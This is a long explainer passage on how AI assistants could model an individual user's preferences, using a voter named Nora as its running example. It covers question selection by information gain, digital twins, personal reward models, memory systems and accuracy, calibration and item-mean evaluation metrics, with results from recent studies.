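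The questionnaire also let people avoid trade-offs. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 on average, factual content at 89, good writing at 87 and safety at just over 80. Someone who rates all four highly hasn't shown which she would give up when a more cautious answer is less helpful. Nora has to make that sort of decision when she votes on a ballot measure, because she may sincerely want affordable rents, quiet streets and plenty of parking.

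These general priorities were somewhat informative, since people who put more weight on a quality tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it. But the priorities did not reliably predict how people responded to measurable features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases. Concrete requests were more useful. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later answers, while their general priorities did not predict that weight. Similarly, Nora's remark that she dreads losing her parking space should help the assistant more than a statement that she values community.

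Some omissions are deliberate. People often adjust their answers to match what they think others will approve of, which survey researchers call *social desirability bias*. Nora may tell her assistant that the city should build more homes because her friends all say so, and then vote against new housing in private. A retest wouldn't reveal this, because she would probably give the same answer each time.

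### Choosing the next question

Users will answer only a limited number of questions, so an assistant should ask the ones likely to teach it the most. *Information gain* measures how much an answer is expected to reduce the assistant's uncertainty, in units called *bits*. One bit is the amount learned from an answer that settles which of two equally likely possibilities is true.

Suppose the assistant thinks Nora is equally likely to be the type of voter who would accept larger buildings on her own street or the type who wants new homes to go elsewhere. If it asked whether she would mind four homes on the plot next door, 10% of the first type and 90% of the second would say yes. If it asked whether parking is difficult near her home, 40% of the first type and 60% of the second would say yes.

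Before she answers, the chance of a yes is 50% for either question. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer, called its *entropy*, depends on the probability *p* of a yes:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

At 50% the entropy is 1 bit. If the assistant already knew her type, some uncertainty about her answer would remain: 0.47 bits for the question about the plot next door and 0.97 bits for the one about parking. Information gain is the difference:

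| | Entropy of her answer | Entropy if her type were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes next door (90/10) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Parking (60/40) | 1 bit | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |

The question about homes next door provides about 18 times as much information as the parking question. A yes to the question about homes raises the probability that Nora is the second type from 50% to 90%, while a yes to the parking question raises it only to 60%.

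A simpler rule would be to ask the question whose answer the assistant is least sure of, but that rule can't separate these two questions, since both answers start at 50%. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty about one answer from information about the pattern behind all of a user's preferences. If both types of user split evenly on a question, the answer is very uncertain, but asking it doesn't help the assistant work out which type the user is.

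The best question also changes as the user answers. Once Nora has said yes, another 90/10 question about the same two types would yield only about 0.21 bits, provided each type's answers to the two questions are independent. *VISTA* (2026) uses a similar calculation, and stops asking when the best remaining question is worth less than a set fraction of what the best first question was worth. A user with an unusual mix of views may therefore have to answer more questions than one whose views are easy to infer.

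The assistant also has to decide what to ask about. A question about party loyalty might reveal a lot about Nora's general politics but almost nothing about her vote on zoning. *VISTA* scores questions by how much they are expected to reveal about the answers it needs to predict. *GUIDE* (2026) scores them by how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty about how the user ranks the options. *GUIDE* can also compare different types of question on the same scale, so an assistant could work out whether asking for a rating or a direct choice would be more useful.

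*BED-LLM* (2025) applies this approach to existing language models without retraining them, which suits a new user with no data to train on. But all these methods depend on estimates of how different people would answer. The question is excellent if 90% of the second type really would object to the building next door, but if that figure only reflects a stereotype, the model may reach a wrong conclusion about Nora with high confidence after one answer.

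### Language models as interviewers

A language model can also ask open-ended questions and follow up on the replies. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained to question users tended to start with broad topics and move on to details, as its training examples did. That order seems sensible, but it doesn't show whether the questions improve predictions.

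In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with American homeowners and a company that makes windows and doors. GPT-5.1 interviewed 139 people and chose its own follow-up questions. Another 154 people recorded spoken answers to fixed questions on the same topics, and professional interviewers spoke to 24 more. The groups differed in size because the researchers aimed to spend about $5,000 on each.

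People interviewed by GPT-5.1 spoke for 8.1 minutes on average, compared with 4.3 minutes for those given fixed questions, and covered more themes. The researchers identified 252 distinct customer needs in the transcripts. Of these, 238 appeared in the GPT-5.1 interviews, 188 in the responses to fixed questions and 109 in the human interviews, though the human interviewers found about as many needs per interview as GPT-5.1 did.

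The researchers then used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to build a digital twin of each person in the two automated groups. The twins predicted how people would rate adverts they had not discussed, and how they would rank marketing claims. On the ratings, where 1 is perfect, twins scored 0.743 after a GPT-5.1 interview and 0.742 after fixed questions. Twins built from background facts alone scored 0.731 and 0.726 in the same two groups. The full twins also had answers to personality-style questionnaires, so even this small gain can't be attributed to the interviews alone.

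Follow-up questions doubled the amount people said but made no detectable difference to the predictions. This isn't evidence against choosing questions by information gain, because GPT-5.1's task was to explore how people buy windows, not to choose questions for their predictive value. People's reactions to an advert often drew on things that had never come up, and a more thorough conversation about windows did little to bring them up. An interviewer preparing to vote on Nora's behalf should ask about the terms of the housing measure, even if she would talk for longer about her landlord.

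### How few examples are enough

Deng and colleagues found that adding the person's response to one similar advert raised the twins' rating accuracy from 0.743 to 0.787, a bigger gain than the whole interview had produced. They suggest that the extra response may have shown how generous the person's ratings tended to be. Consistent with this, adding a similar example did not clearly improve predictions of how people ranked the marketing claims, where generosity makes no difference. Voting is more like ranking than rating, so the gain may not carry over to votes.

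The same doubt applies to *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026), which used 301 young smokers' ratings of messages meant to help them quit. Given a profile of the person and seven of their past ratings, the best systems, all built on Grok-4-Fast, predicted between 45% and 49% of new ratings exactly on a five-point scale. Without the person's own past ratings, no language model exceeded 39%. Adding examples of other people's ratings raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, so it mattered whose ratings the model was given. But a person's seven ratings reflect how they use the scale as well as their taste in messages.

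Chen and colleagues' participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to estimate reliably how much any one person cared about features such as length. Personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11. Two choices were enough in the lottery experiment because the researchers had picked problems on which people differ, whereas six ordinary conversations may not include any such problems.

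### When to ask and when to watch

A user's choices are a better guide than their stated preferences when they have made many similar choices, had a reasonable range of options and seemed content afterwards. An assistant can learn a user's favourite coffee this way without asking. It should ask when the user has never faced the choice, when they want to change a habit, or when a mistake would be serious. For example, a shopping history without peanuts doesn't show whether the user is allergic to them or merely dislikes them.

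On the housing measure, the assistant has little choice but to ask. Ballots are secret, so it normally has no record of how she voted before, and few of her purchases relate to zoning. Its questions should be concrete and include the trade-off. For example, it could ask whether she would accept four homes next door if that meant slightly lower rents across the city.

Nora's statements and choices may still conflict, and the result can then depend on which company's model the assistant uses. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, the written instructions and past choices given to an agent pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of the predictions. In those cases, the agent followed the written instructions 67% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 and 49% of the time with GPT-5.4. Ellis and Huang suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they did not test this.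 Two assistants with identical evidence about Nora could therefore vote in opposite ways without her having any reason to expect it.

A fixed rule would be predictable, but it would be wrong for some users. Always following choices repeats people's mistakes, and correcting everyone in the same direction ignores differences in what they want. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people work out what they want on reflection. Nora's assistant could point out that her remark about building more homes seems to conflict with her fundraiser ticket, and ask which is closer to her view.

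## Building a model of one user

Suppose Nora tells her assistant that she does want more homes built but worries about parking. The assistant now has that answer and two years of chats and orders, and it still needs a way to turn them into a prediction of her vote. Developers have four main methods, which they can combine:

| Method | Data | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the record in the prompt | Anything written about the user | A long prompt for every question | Summaries lose detail, and long records bury it |
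| Retrieve relevant memories | A searchable store of entries | A search and a shorter prompt for every question | The search misses entries that matter |
| Learn a personal reward model | The user's choices between pairs of options, plus other users' choices | Training a shared model once, then a quick calculation for each user | The model predicts what most people would choose |
| Fine-tune on the user's answers | Hundreds of answers or more | Training and storing a separate version for each user | The model memorises old answers |

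### Putting the record in the prompt

The simplest method requires no training. The assistant puts its information about Nora into a prompt as text, adds the question and has a language model predict her answer. Nora can correct a mistake by editing the text. The developer mainly has to decide how much of her record to include and whether to summarise it.

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tested both decisions on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run since 1984. They built digital twins of 500 participants from up to 766 answers each and had the twins answer 183 held-out questions from the same survey. They used versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and Ministral 3 small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

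Twins with the full record scored an average of 5.2 percentage points higher on accuracy than twins with only 38 demographic facts, and the correlation between their answers and people's real ones was 0.22 higher. The highest correlation was 0.59, about three times what Peng and colleagues found. Qwen 3's accuracy rose from about 0.65 with no personal information to 0.76 with the full record, a gain of about 0.11, compared with 0.014 in Peng and colleagues' studies.

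Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that their panel contains more information about individuals per answer. The choice of test questions probably mattered too. Only seven of the 183 were about attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others were about work, income, housing or migration, where one fact about a person's life often implies another. If a twin's record shows that someone is retired, the model can easily infer that she has no commute. Nora's record contains fewer such clues to her view on zoning.

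The researchers also compared the raw record, laid out as questions and answers, with a written summary. When they included every answer, all three models were more accurate with the raw record, by up to 9.8 percentage points. The raw record was also nearly three times as long, averaging 14,863 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5,354 for the summary.

The summaries lost some nuance. One participant chose "does not apply at all", the lowest of six options, when asked whether she gets annoyed if others take her attention away. Her summary said only that she does not get annoyed. The format made almost no difference to the correlations, so the summaries apparently preserved how participants ranked relative to one another but lost some precision about their exact answers.

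Letting the models reason before they answered raised the correlations for Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 but hardly changed accuracy. It also took 3 to 21 times as long, depending on the model.

### Choosing the relevant evidence

The last quarter of the German record added only about one percentage point to accuracy, so a developer might reasonably leave some of it out. Kinzinger and Hartmann tried adding the questions with the most varied answers first, but this worked no better than adding questions at random. A question that divides people evenly may be unrelated to the one the assistant needs to answer.

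Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, selected evidence by its relevance instead. They used the 40-product shopping exercise from Twin-2K-500. Their method works in three steps:

1. A language model reads some of the product questions and proposes traits that might affect the answers. It then finds each person's survey answers that bear on each trait.
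2. The system predicts purchases with and without the evidence for each trait, and keeps the traits that improve accuracy.
3. The system writes rules for when each remaining trait should affect a prediction, and tests different ways of combining them.

The researchers ran these steps on 20 people and 20 products. Two of the six proposed traits remained: restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. These were based on only seven survey questions in total.

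The test used 30 other people and the other 20 products. GPT-5.4-nano predicted 56% to 57% of purchases correctly from the full survey record, and 62% to 63% from the seven answers and the rules. The ranges cover two rounds of the survey, and people gave the same answer in both rounds 85% of the time. The larger GPT-5.4, given the full record, was not detectably more accurate than the small model given the seven answers and the rules.

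This was a small test on one kind of decision. The researchers also changed the evidence and the rules together, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from leaving things out. Still, the approach would suit a ballot. Nora's assistant could read the measure, list what might sway a voter, such as rents, parking and the look of the street, and then search her record for evidence on each.

### Retrieving relevant memories

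A user's record may grow too long to fit in a prompt, or too expensive to include every time. The assistant can then use retrieval. It splits the record into short entries and converts each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When Nora asks a question, the assistant converts it in the same way, finds the entries with the most similar embeddings, and puts only those in the prompt.

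The entries most similar to a query aren't always the most relevant. A search for entries about the housing measure would probably find Nora's remark about building more homes. It could easily miss her ticket to the neighbourhood association's dinner, because the receipt doesn't mention housing. It might also find a view she has since abandoned.

Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, compared several ways of giving an assistant a user's history. Their system, also called HabitusMem, is a small model trained to read the history and the user's current request, and to write notes on whatever in the history bears on that request. With Qwen3.5-397B as the assistant, accuracy on 5,000 multiple-choice questions was as follows:

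| What the assistant received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No history | 44.6% |
| Retrieved passages | 46.0% |
| A summary of the history | 48.4% |
| HabitusMem's notes | 53.7% |
| The full history | 56.9% |

Retrieval helped more with another assistant, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It raised accuracy from about 27% to 39%, though HabitusMem's notes raised it to 48%. Both assistants did best when given the full history, but these histories were short enough to fit in a prompt.

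Irrelevant notes can also make an assistant less accurate. When the researchers hid the current request from HabitusMem, Qwen's accuracy fell to about 40%, lower than with no history at all. An assistant that prepares its notes on Nora before it knows what she will ask could have the same problem.

### Learning a personal reward model

Companies train assistants partly on people's choices between two replies to the same request. They use these choices to build a *reward model*, a program that gives each reply a score, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. A personal reward model scores replies for one user.

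The score depends on the reply's features, such as how detailed or formal it is, and on how much the user cares about each one. If *f*(*a*) is the list of features of reply *a*, and *w*ᵤ is the list of user *u*'s weights, the score is

*r*ᵤ(*a*) = *w*ᵤ · *f*(*a*)

The dot means that each weight is multiplied by the matching feature and the results are added up. The logistic function then turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

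P(*u* prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᵤ(*a*) − *r*ᵤ(*b*)))

Suppose Nora's weights are 1.2 for detail and −0.5 for formality, because she likes detailed replies and mildly dislikes formal ones. Reply *a* scores 0.5 higher than reply *b* on detail and 0.2 higher on formality. The difference between the scores is

1.2 × 0.5 + (−0.5) × 0.2 = 0.5

and the probability that she prefers *a* is 1 / (1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88. The formula therefore allows for some inconsistency, with more of it when a choice is close. The participants in Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment behaved in the same way.

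To learn the weights, the system starts with a guess and adjusts it after each real choice. The adjustment is larger when the choice was less expected. With a step size of 1, the result is:

| Nora's choice | New weights | New probability that she prefers *a* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, as expected | (1.39, −0.42) | 0.65 |
| *b*, less expected | (0.89, −0.62) | 0.58 |

The same formula could score a yes vote and a no vote if the features described the likely effects of the measure. But weights cannot make up for a missing feature, so if no feature captures parking, the model will attribute Nora's objections to something else. Her choices also reveal only the difference between scores. Scores of 3 and 2.5 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0.5, so the model might learn that she prefers yes to no without learning whether she likes either.

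### Why one model for everyone fails

Developers usually pool all users' choices to train a single reward model. Suppose 60% of users prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. The pooled model gives A a probability of 0.6, so an assistant that picks the higher-scoring reply always picks A, which is wrong for 40% of users. Picking randomly, with a 60% chance of A, would be worse, because it would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Data from more users wouldn't reduce the error, because the pooled model's probability is already correct.

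A pooled model would learn the same 0.6 probability of picking A whether every user picked A six times in ten or 60% of users always picked A and the rest always picked B. A personal model would add little in the first case, because the users would differ only by chance, but it could be right every time in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires several choices from the same person, so developers need to record who made each choice.

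A model trained on many users' pooled preferences sometimes suits none of them. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated users who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. A reward model trained on the users' pooled choices averaged their goals, and the robot ended up in the wrong place for all of them. An assistant could make a similar mistake by writing medium-length replies when some users want one line and others want a page.

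### Borrowing from other users

One user rarely makes enough choices to train a separate model of their preferences. Reward models often describe a reply with thousands of numbers, and a system can't learn 4,096 weights from a user's last four choices. If people's preferences follow a few common patterns, though, the system can learn those patterns from everyone's choices and use each user's own choices only to work out which patterns fit them.

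Poddar and colleagues model each user with *variational preference learning*, or VPL. One neural network, the encoder, takes several of a user's choices and produces a short list of numbers, called a vector, along with a measure of uncertainty. Another network, the decoder, uses the vector to score replies. Researchers call the vector a *latent variable* because nobody observes it directly. The two networks train together on many users' choices, with a penalty for vectors that fall far from a standard bell curve. Once a new user has made a few choices, the encoder produces her vector without further training.

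However, the decoder can learn to ignore the vector. Kim and Kim (2026) found this when they tested VPL with Llama 3 models in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the runs where this happened, replacing a user's vector with random noise barely changed the predictions, so a company could store a vector for Nora and still treat her like everyone else.

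One way to stop an encoder from giving everyone the same vector is to invent an opposite for each user, who makes the reverse of every choice. Training then pushes the user's vector and the opposite's vector to point in opposite directions. The method also changes how the system builds the user's vector and how much that vector affects the scores.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler structure. It learns a small set of shared scoring functions, and each user's score for a reply is a weighted average of them. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, so LoRe could not use the weights of 1.2 and −0.5 from the example above. It would instead need a shared function that favours informal replies, and would give it more weight for Nora.

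This structure is called *low-rank* because it replaces one large table of preferences with two small ones. A table of 1,000 users' scores for 10,000 replies has 10 million entries. With five shared functions, the system needs only 5,000 weights for the users and 50,000 scores for the replies. When a new user arrives, the system keeps the shared functions fixed and learns only her five weights.

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to learn from a few examples in its prompt, an approach known as *few-shot* learning. Each training exercise includes several choices by one user and a new pair of replies, and the model must predict which reply that user would prefer. After training on many users, it can adapt to Nora from a few of her choices. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, then uses it to write a reply.

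### Results with simulated and real users

Researchers often test these methods on simulated users, which are cheap and can make any number of choices. Kim and Kim simulated users who each cared about one of four qualities: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. Bose and colleagues tested both simulated and real users. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred reply; guessing would score 50%. The LoRe results are for new users, whose choices were not used to train the shared functions.

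| Test | Pooled model | VPL | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users with four priorities | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% (Kim and Kim) |
| 1,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 86.5% | 93.3% (LoRe) |
| 20 real people comparing summaries of Reddit posts | 64.3% | 62.7% | 66.7% (LoRe) |
| 643 real people comparing chatbot replies | 61.0% | 58.2% | 71.0% (LoRe) |

LoRe's success with simulated users is unsurprising because Bose and colleagues created each user as a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. Real people's preferences might not have this structure.

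In both tests with real people, VPL did worse than the pooled model, while LoRe beat it by 2 points in one test and 10 in the other. The 10-point gain is remarkable because those people supplied fewer than four choices each, on average. LoRe's accuracy rose as users supplied more choices, so the personal data helped. But in Chen and colleagues' study, where people also had only a handful of conversations each, personal information hardly improved predictions. The two studies used different models and methods, and it would be unwise to rely on the larger gain until another team reproduces it.

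Singh and colleagues instead measured how often a judge preferred the personalised reply to one from the original model. With 1,500 simulated users and an AI judge, FSPO won 82.6% of the time. A model trained on pooled choices won 72.4%, so most of FSPO's improvement over 50% didn't come from personalisation. The version that first described the user won 90.3%, almost as often as a model given each simulated user's true description. That description contains nearly everything there is to know about a simulated user, but it wouldn't for a person like Nora.

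The researchers also ran a test with 50 real people. FSPO's replies won 68.2% of the time against the original model and 72.3% against one fine-tuned on varied replies from the training data. The test left out the pooled model that had done well with simulated users, so some of FSPO's advantage may again have come from better replies in general. The researchers avoided questions about people's values and focused on matters such as travel, so their results are better evidence for personalised advice than for personalised voting.

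### Fine-tuning on the user's answers

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes the model's internal numbers, called parameters. For Nora, a developer would turn each of her past answers into an example, train the model to reproduce most of them and use the rest to test it. To reduce the cost, developers often leave the original model unchanged and train a small add-on, or *adapter*, which the system loads whenever she asks a question.

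Even an adapter is large compared with one person's data. A typical small adapter for a single table of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters has 65,536 adjustable numbers (2 × 4,096 × 8). If Nora has answered 500 questions, the model may memorise her answers during training. It will then do well on those questions but no better than before on new ones.

An adapter is also hard to inspect and correct. Nora can read and delete a note in her assistant's memory, but she can't find her remark about housing among an adapter's 65,536 numbers. To remove the remark's influence reliably, the developer would have to retrain the adapter without it.

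Researchers more often fine-tune one model on many people's answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that its developers trained on 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Pooling answers gives a model far more evidence about how people tend to choose, but it may improve predictions for the group without improving them for each member.

### When preferences change

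Nora might say in March that she supports the housing measure and in October that she doesn't. If the assistant replaced the old entry with the new one, it would lose the evidence that she had wavered, and the new answer may be noise. If it kept both entries without marking which was current, it might retrieve the wrong one.

Probability theory offers a more careful approach. The assistant should first allow for the chance that Nora has changed her mind since it last heard from her, and then weigh the new evidence:

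new belief in a view ∝ chance of the evidence if she holds that view × chance that she holds it now, given the old belief

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the beliefs about all the possible views must be scaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that Nora supports the measure, and she has a 5% chance of switching sides each month. After a month without news, its belief should fall to 77% (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05). After a year, it should be about 58%, because evidence becomes less reliable as it ages.

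Now suppose that after one month she complains about parking, which 20% of supporters and 60% of opponents would do. The new belief that she supports the measure is

(0.77 × 0.20) / (0.77 × 0.20 + 0.23 × 0.60) = 0.53

The assistant has gone from fairly confident to nearly undecided, so it should ask her again. Treating the complaint as a firm no would have been an overreaction.

Choosing the step size for updates to a personal reward model involves the same trade-off. If the steps are large, one careless choice can change Nora's weights a lot, but if they are small, the model may take months to reflect a real change in her preferences.

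Lu and colleagues use the belief equation to explain their design, but HabitusMem doesn't calculate any probabilities. It writes each belief as a line of text with its evidence, its scope (the situations where it applies) and its status. Notes on Nora might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants more homes built | One remark in a chat | The city in general | Active |
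| Wants to buy a flat | Several chats about mortgages | Her own finances | Superseded: she renewed her lease |
| Buys children's bicycles | One order | A present for her nephew | Applies to that order only |

The scope column would stop an agent from treating Nora as a parent because of one present. The evidence column would show that the note about her view on housing is based on a single remark. HabitusMem keeps the original history and rewrites its notes when the history or the request changes, so a mistake in one set of notes won't necessarily carry over to the next.

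These extra columns helped only a little. With them, the system scored 1.3 percentage points higher on the multiple-choice questions than a version trained to write plain notes when Qwen was the assistant, and 1.9 points higher when DeepSeek was. Lu and colleagues report that the system still makes mistakes with preferences that users have withdrawn.

A user can withdraw a preference without changing it. Nora may ask her assistant to stop using what she said about housing but still want more homes built. If the assistant respects her request, it will have to predict her vote without one of the few pieces of direct evidence it had.

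## Scoring predictions about one person

However a developer builds Nora's user model, someone has to check its predictions against her real answers. A company might say its assistant predicts users' opinions with 85% accuracy. Before trusting it with her ballot, Nora would need to know how the company calculated this figure and what a system with no information about her would have scored.

### Accuracy and correlation

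Researchers usually score predictions on a numerical scale in the same way as retests, by how far they miss in either direction relative to the scale's range:

accuracy = 1 − (average absolute error ÷ range of the scale)

Suppose four of Nora's neighbours rate their support for the housing measure from 0 to 100, and two imaginary systems predict their answers:

| | Amir | Beth | Carl | Paul | Accuracy |
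|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 30 | 50 | 60 | 80 | |
| Constant guess | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 0.85 |
| Shifted guess | 50 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 0.80 |

The constant guess is the average of the four answers, and it misses by 25, 5, 5 and 25 points, or 15 on average. The shifted guess is less accurate because it is 20 points too high every time, but it puts the neighbours in the right order and gets every gap between them right. If everyone who answers above 50 votes yes, the shifted guess also predicts three of the four votes correctly, while the constant guess predicts two.

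Researchers calculate correlation across people separately for each question. The shifted guess has a correlation of 1. The correlation for the constant guess is undefined because the predictions don't vary, and Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0. Correlation alone would not reveal the shifted guess's 20-point error, but a developer with a reliable poll could remove that error by subtracting 20 from every prediction. Applying such a correction to the constant guess would still leave Amir and Paul with the same prediction.

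The two measures also diverge with real data. One of Peng and colleagues' studies asked people how much they felt a lack of control. Giving the twins the full personal record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Researchers can also calculate correlation across questions for one person, and a model can score well on this version without knowing anything about her. Suppose Nora and her city rate four proposals:

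| | City average | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing roads | 90 | 80 |
| Allowing four homes on a plot | 62 | 35 |
| A new bus line | 40 | 50 |
| Higher parking charges | 15 | 10 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.88, so a system that always predicted the city average would seem to model Nora's preferences well. But its predictions would reflect only that most people like smooth roads and dislike parking charges, and it would get her vote on housing wrong.

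Ahn and colleagues calculated this correlation for 1,567 people from Peng and colleagues' studies. It averaged 0.35 for the twins' predictions and 0.415 for other people's average answers. Correlations from different studies are comparable only if they are of the same kind. Peng and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Joon Sung Park and colleagues found a much higher correlation than their own 0.20, but calculated it across questions.

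### Normalised accuracy

Normalised accuracy divides a model's accuracy by people's test-retest consistency. If the four neighbours matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 0.90, the constant guess would score 94% (0.85 ÷ 0.90) and the shifted guess 89%. A company whose system gives everyone the same answer could then claim that the system predicts people 94% as well as they predict themselves.

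Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) reported in *Twin-2K-500* that their twins had an accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of people's retest accuracy. Random guessing would reach 72% of retest accuracy, so most of the 88% required no skill. On a scale where random guessing is 0 and retest accuracy is 1, the twins scored about 0.56.

Dividing a model's score by the retest score is still useful because it avoids penalising the model for people's inconsistency. But a normalised score needs a baseline for comparison as much as a raw score does, and it can exceed 100% because a model can score higher than the retest.

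### Calibration

A voting agent should attach a probability to each prediction, so that it can ask the user when it is unsure. Its probabilities are *calibrated* if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

Suppose a city has two equally large groups of voters. In the first, 90% will vote yes on the housing measure, and in the second, 50% will. Three imaginary systems estimate each person's chance of voting yes:

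| | First group | Second group | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for everyone | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Separate, calibrated estimates | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Overconfident estimates | 100% | 0% | 0.30 |

If each system voted for the likelier option, and the second tossed a coin at 50%, all three would cast the right vote 70% of the time. Match rate would not distinguish them. The *Brier score* does. It is the average of

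(probability of yes − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, so lower scores are better. The first system is calibrated overall but treats everyone alike. The second is calibrated and also separates the groups, so an agent using it could vote for people in the first group and consult people in the second. With the third system, an agent would vote for everyone without asking, and would get half of the second group wrong.

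The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a system gets its best average score by giving the true probabilities. Another is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what actually happened. Log loss penalises false certainty more severely than the Brier score does, and one wrong prediction made with 100% confidence makes the loss infinite. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which tests language models as survey respondents, recommends using a proper scoring rule to score a model's probabilities against each person's own answers.

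### Comparing twins with the item mean

Real models sometimes behave much like the constant guess. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) describes a survey question on which people's answers averaged 2.07 and a model's averaged 1.99. The people chose every option from 1 to 4, but the model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, even though it had a different persona for each respondent.

Ahn and colleagues distinguish three standards that a model might meet:

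- *Item-mean fidelity*: its average prediction for each question matches people's average answer.
- *Distributional fidelity*: its predictions also have the same spread and shape as people's answers.
- *Individual fidelity*: each prediction also matches the right person's answer.

Shuffling perfect predictions among the respondents would preserve the first two and destroy the third.

A review examined 77 papers about using language models in place of human respondents. Of the 52 that applied such models and supported their use, 35 tested only averages, 11 tested distributions, and six compared predictions with each participant's answers to several questions. None of those six reported how well each question's average answer would have predicted individual participants' answers.

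Ahn and colleagues then made that comparison with four existing datasets: Twin-2K-500, Peng and colleagues' new studies, SocSci210 (a collection of 210 social science experiments), and the American National Election Studies (ANES) survey from the 2016 election. The item-mean baseline predicted each person's answer using the average of other people's answers.

| Dataset and model | Model accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Variance in deviations explained |
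|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |

Accuracy is out of 100. The four studies calculated it in slightly different ways, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The item mean scored highest in every row, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In Twin-2K-500, it had a normalised accuracy of 92.6%, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

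The last column is a measure called *de-meaned R²*. To calculate it, the researchers subtracted the human item mean from each answer and each prediction, correlated the results across all people and questions, and squared the correlation:

R² = correlation(answer − item mean, prediction − item mean)²

A model with no information about how people differ scores about 0%. A score of 100% means that the predicted deviations rise and fall exactly with the real ones, though they may still be too large or too small. With an R² of 5%, even after the best straight-line adjustment, the predictions would reduce the typical error by only about 2.5% compared with guessing the item mean (√0.95 ≈ 0.975).

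The highest score, 10.8%, is based on only four questions, and the model did well mainly on two of them, party identification and political ideology. On a question about patriotism, it explained 0.05%.

The item mean may be an unfair baseline because it uses other people's answers to the same question, which the models never saw. A model could predict less accurately than the item mean because it misjudged the average, while still capturing something about the individual. A company that wants to replace a survey could reasonably object to the comparison, because it wouldn't have the average without running the survey. The objection is weaker for a voting agent, because polls exist for many ballot measures and an agent that can't improve on a poll adds nothing personal to it.

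De-meaned R² is also less sensitive than accuracy to whether a model misjudges the average answer to a question. When the researchers removed those errors by subtracting the model's average for each question from its predictions, de-meaned R² for Peng and colleagues' twins rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%. The twins were weak at predicting how people differ, and better information about averages would not have helped much.

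### What the twins miss

A low R² could mean that a model lacks skill or that people's deviations are mostly random. To separate these explanations, Ahn and colleagues divided each deviation into three parts. For Nora, who rates the housing measure at 35 when the average is 62, the parts might be

answer = item mean + general tendency + question-specific view + noise

35 = 62 − 5 − 19 − 3

Her general tendency is how far her answers usually are from the average across all questions. For example, she may be a little less favourable than most people towards anything the city proposes. Her question-specific view is her lasting reaction to this particular measure, and noise is whatever would change if she answered again.

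Repeated answers make it possible to estimate the size of each part. The noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the next, so two deviations resemble each other only as far as they are stable. In Twin-2K-500, the correlation between people's first and second deviations was 0.612, which gives the following division:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| General tendency | 6.4% |
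| Question-specific view | 54.8% |
| Noise | 38.8% |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the most a model could explain without information about the occasion, such as what Nora had just read. The twins explained 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum, so people's inconsistency can't explain most of what the twins missed.

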